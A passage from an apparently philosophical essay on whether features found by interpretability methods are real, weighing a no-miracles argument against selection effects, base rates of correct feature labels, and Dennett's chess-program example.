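We can build a similar argument for features from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of neural networks. A network that had only memorized its training data would fail on new inputs, so one that succeeds must have learned some of the structure in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network's internal computations contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They call an extracted explanation explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough. A realist can then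 argue that it would be a miracle for the predictions of an explanation in terms of features to keep proving correct on new inputs and under new interventions if the network had no such features.

In this argument, the evidence for a particular feature has to come from the success of claims about that feature. The network's ability to generalize shows that it has learned some structure, but not that researchers have found that structure.

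Van Fraassen argued in 1980 that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is not surprising that the surviving ones succeed. Instrumentalists can say the same about probes, because training selects the direction that best predicts the labels. Success on held-out questions of the same kind is therefore also unsurprising. The argument is weaker for successes that played no part in the selection. For example, the harmful-intent probe worked on datasets and jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Selection alone does not explain this, although the probe could be tracking some other property that accompanies harmful intent in all of these datasets.

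Another problem is that most successful claims can be false if true ones are rare to begin with. Suppose that we label 1,000 dictionary entries and only 50 of the labels are right. A right label passes a certain test 95% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The share of passing labels that are right is then

$$\frac{50 \times 0.95}{50 \times 0.95 + 950 \times 0.2} = 20\%$$

Among labels that also pass a second test with the same error rates, 54% are right, and after a third test 85% are. These figures assume that a wrong label that passes one test is no more likely than other wrong labels to pass the next, so repeating nearly the same test would help much less. Nobody knows the real figures for features. But some tests clearly do very little to separate right labels from wrong ones, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for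 neurons.

Some interpretability researchers also doubt what they call the strong feature hypothesis, roughly the idea that a network represents everything along directions with a single meaning each, and that these directions can explain all its behaviour. One of their arguments is that if a network understands "cat" by activating a cat feature, we can ask how it understands the feature. Adding another feature would only raise the same question, starting a regress, so they conclude that the feature must get its meaning from what it does in the network. An effective realist can agree, because Harding's conditions already require the network to use what it represents.

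Another objection is a greater threat to the no-miracles argument. Dennett gave the example of a chess program that someone described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represented this aim. The tendency resulted from many processes working together. Similarly, we might describe a network's behaviour very successfully in terms of a property that no direction in the network represents.

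The no-miracles argument is most convincing for claims about components we can change. Suppose that removing a direction changes the network's answers about one property but not its other answers, and does so through the parts of the network that normally produce answers about that property. It would then be hard to maintain that the property is only a description of the network's overall behaviour. This would be evidence for one feature in one regime, not for the view that the whole network consists of features. Effective realists do not need that broader view, since they can hold that a network represents some properties along directions, while others, perhaps including any goals it has, do not correspond to any single component.
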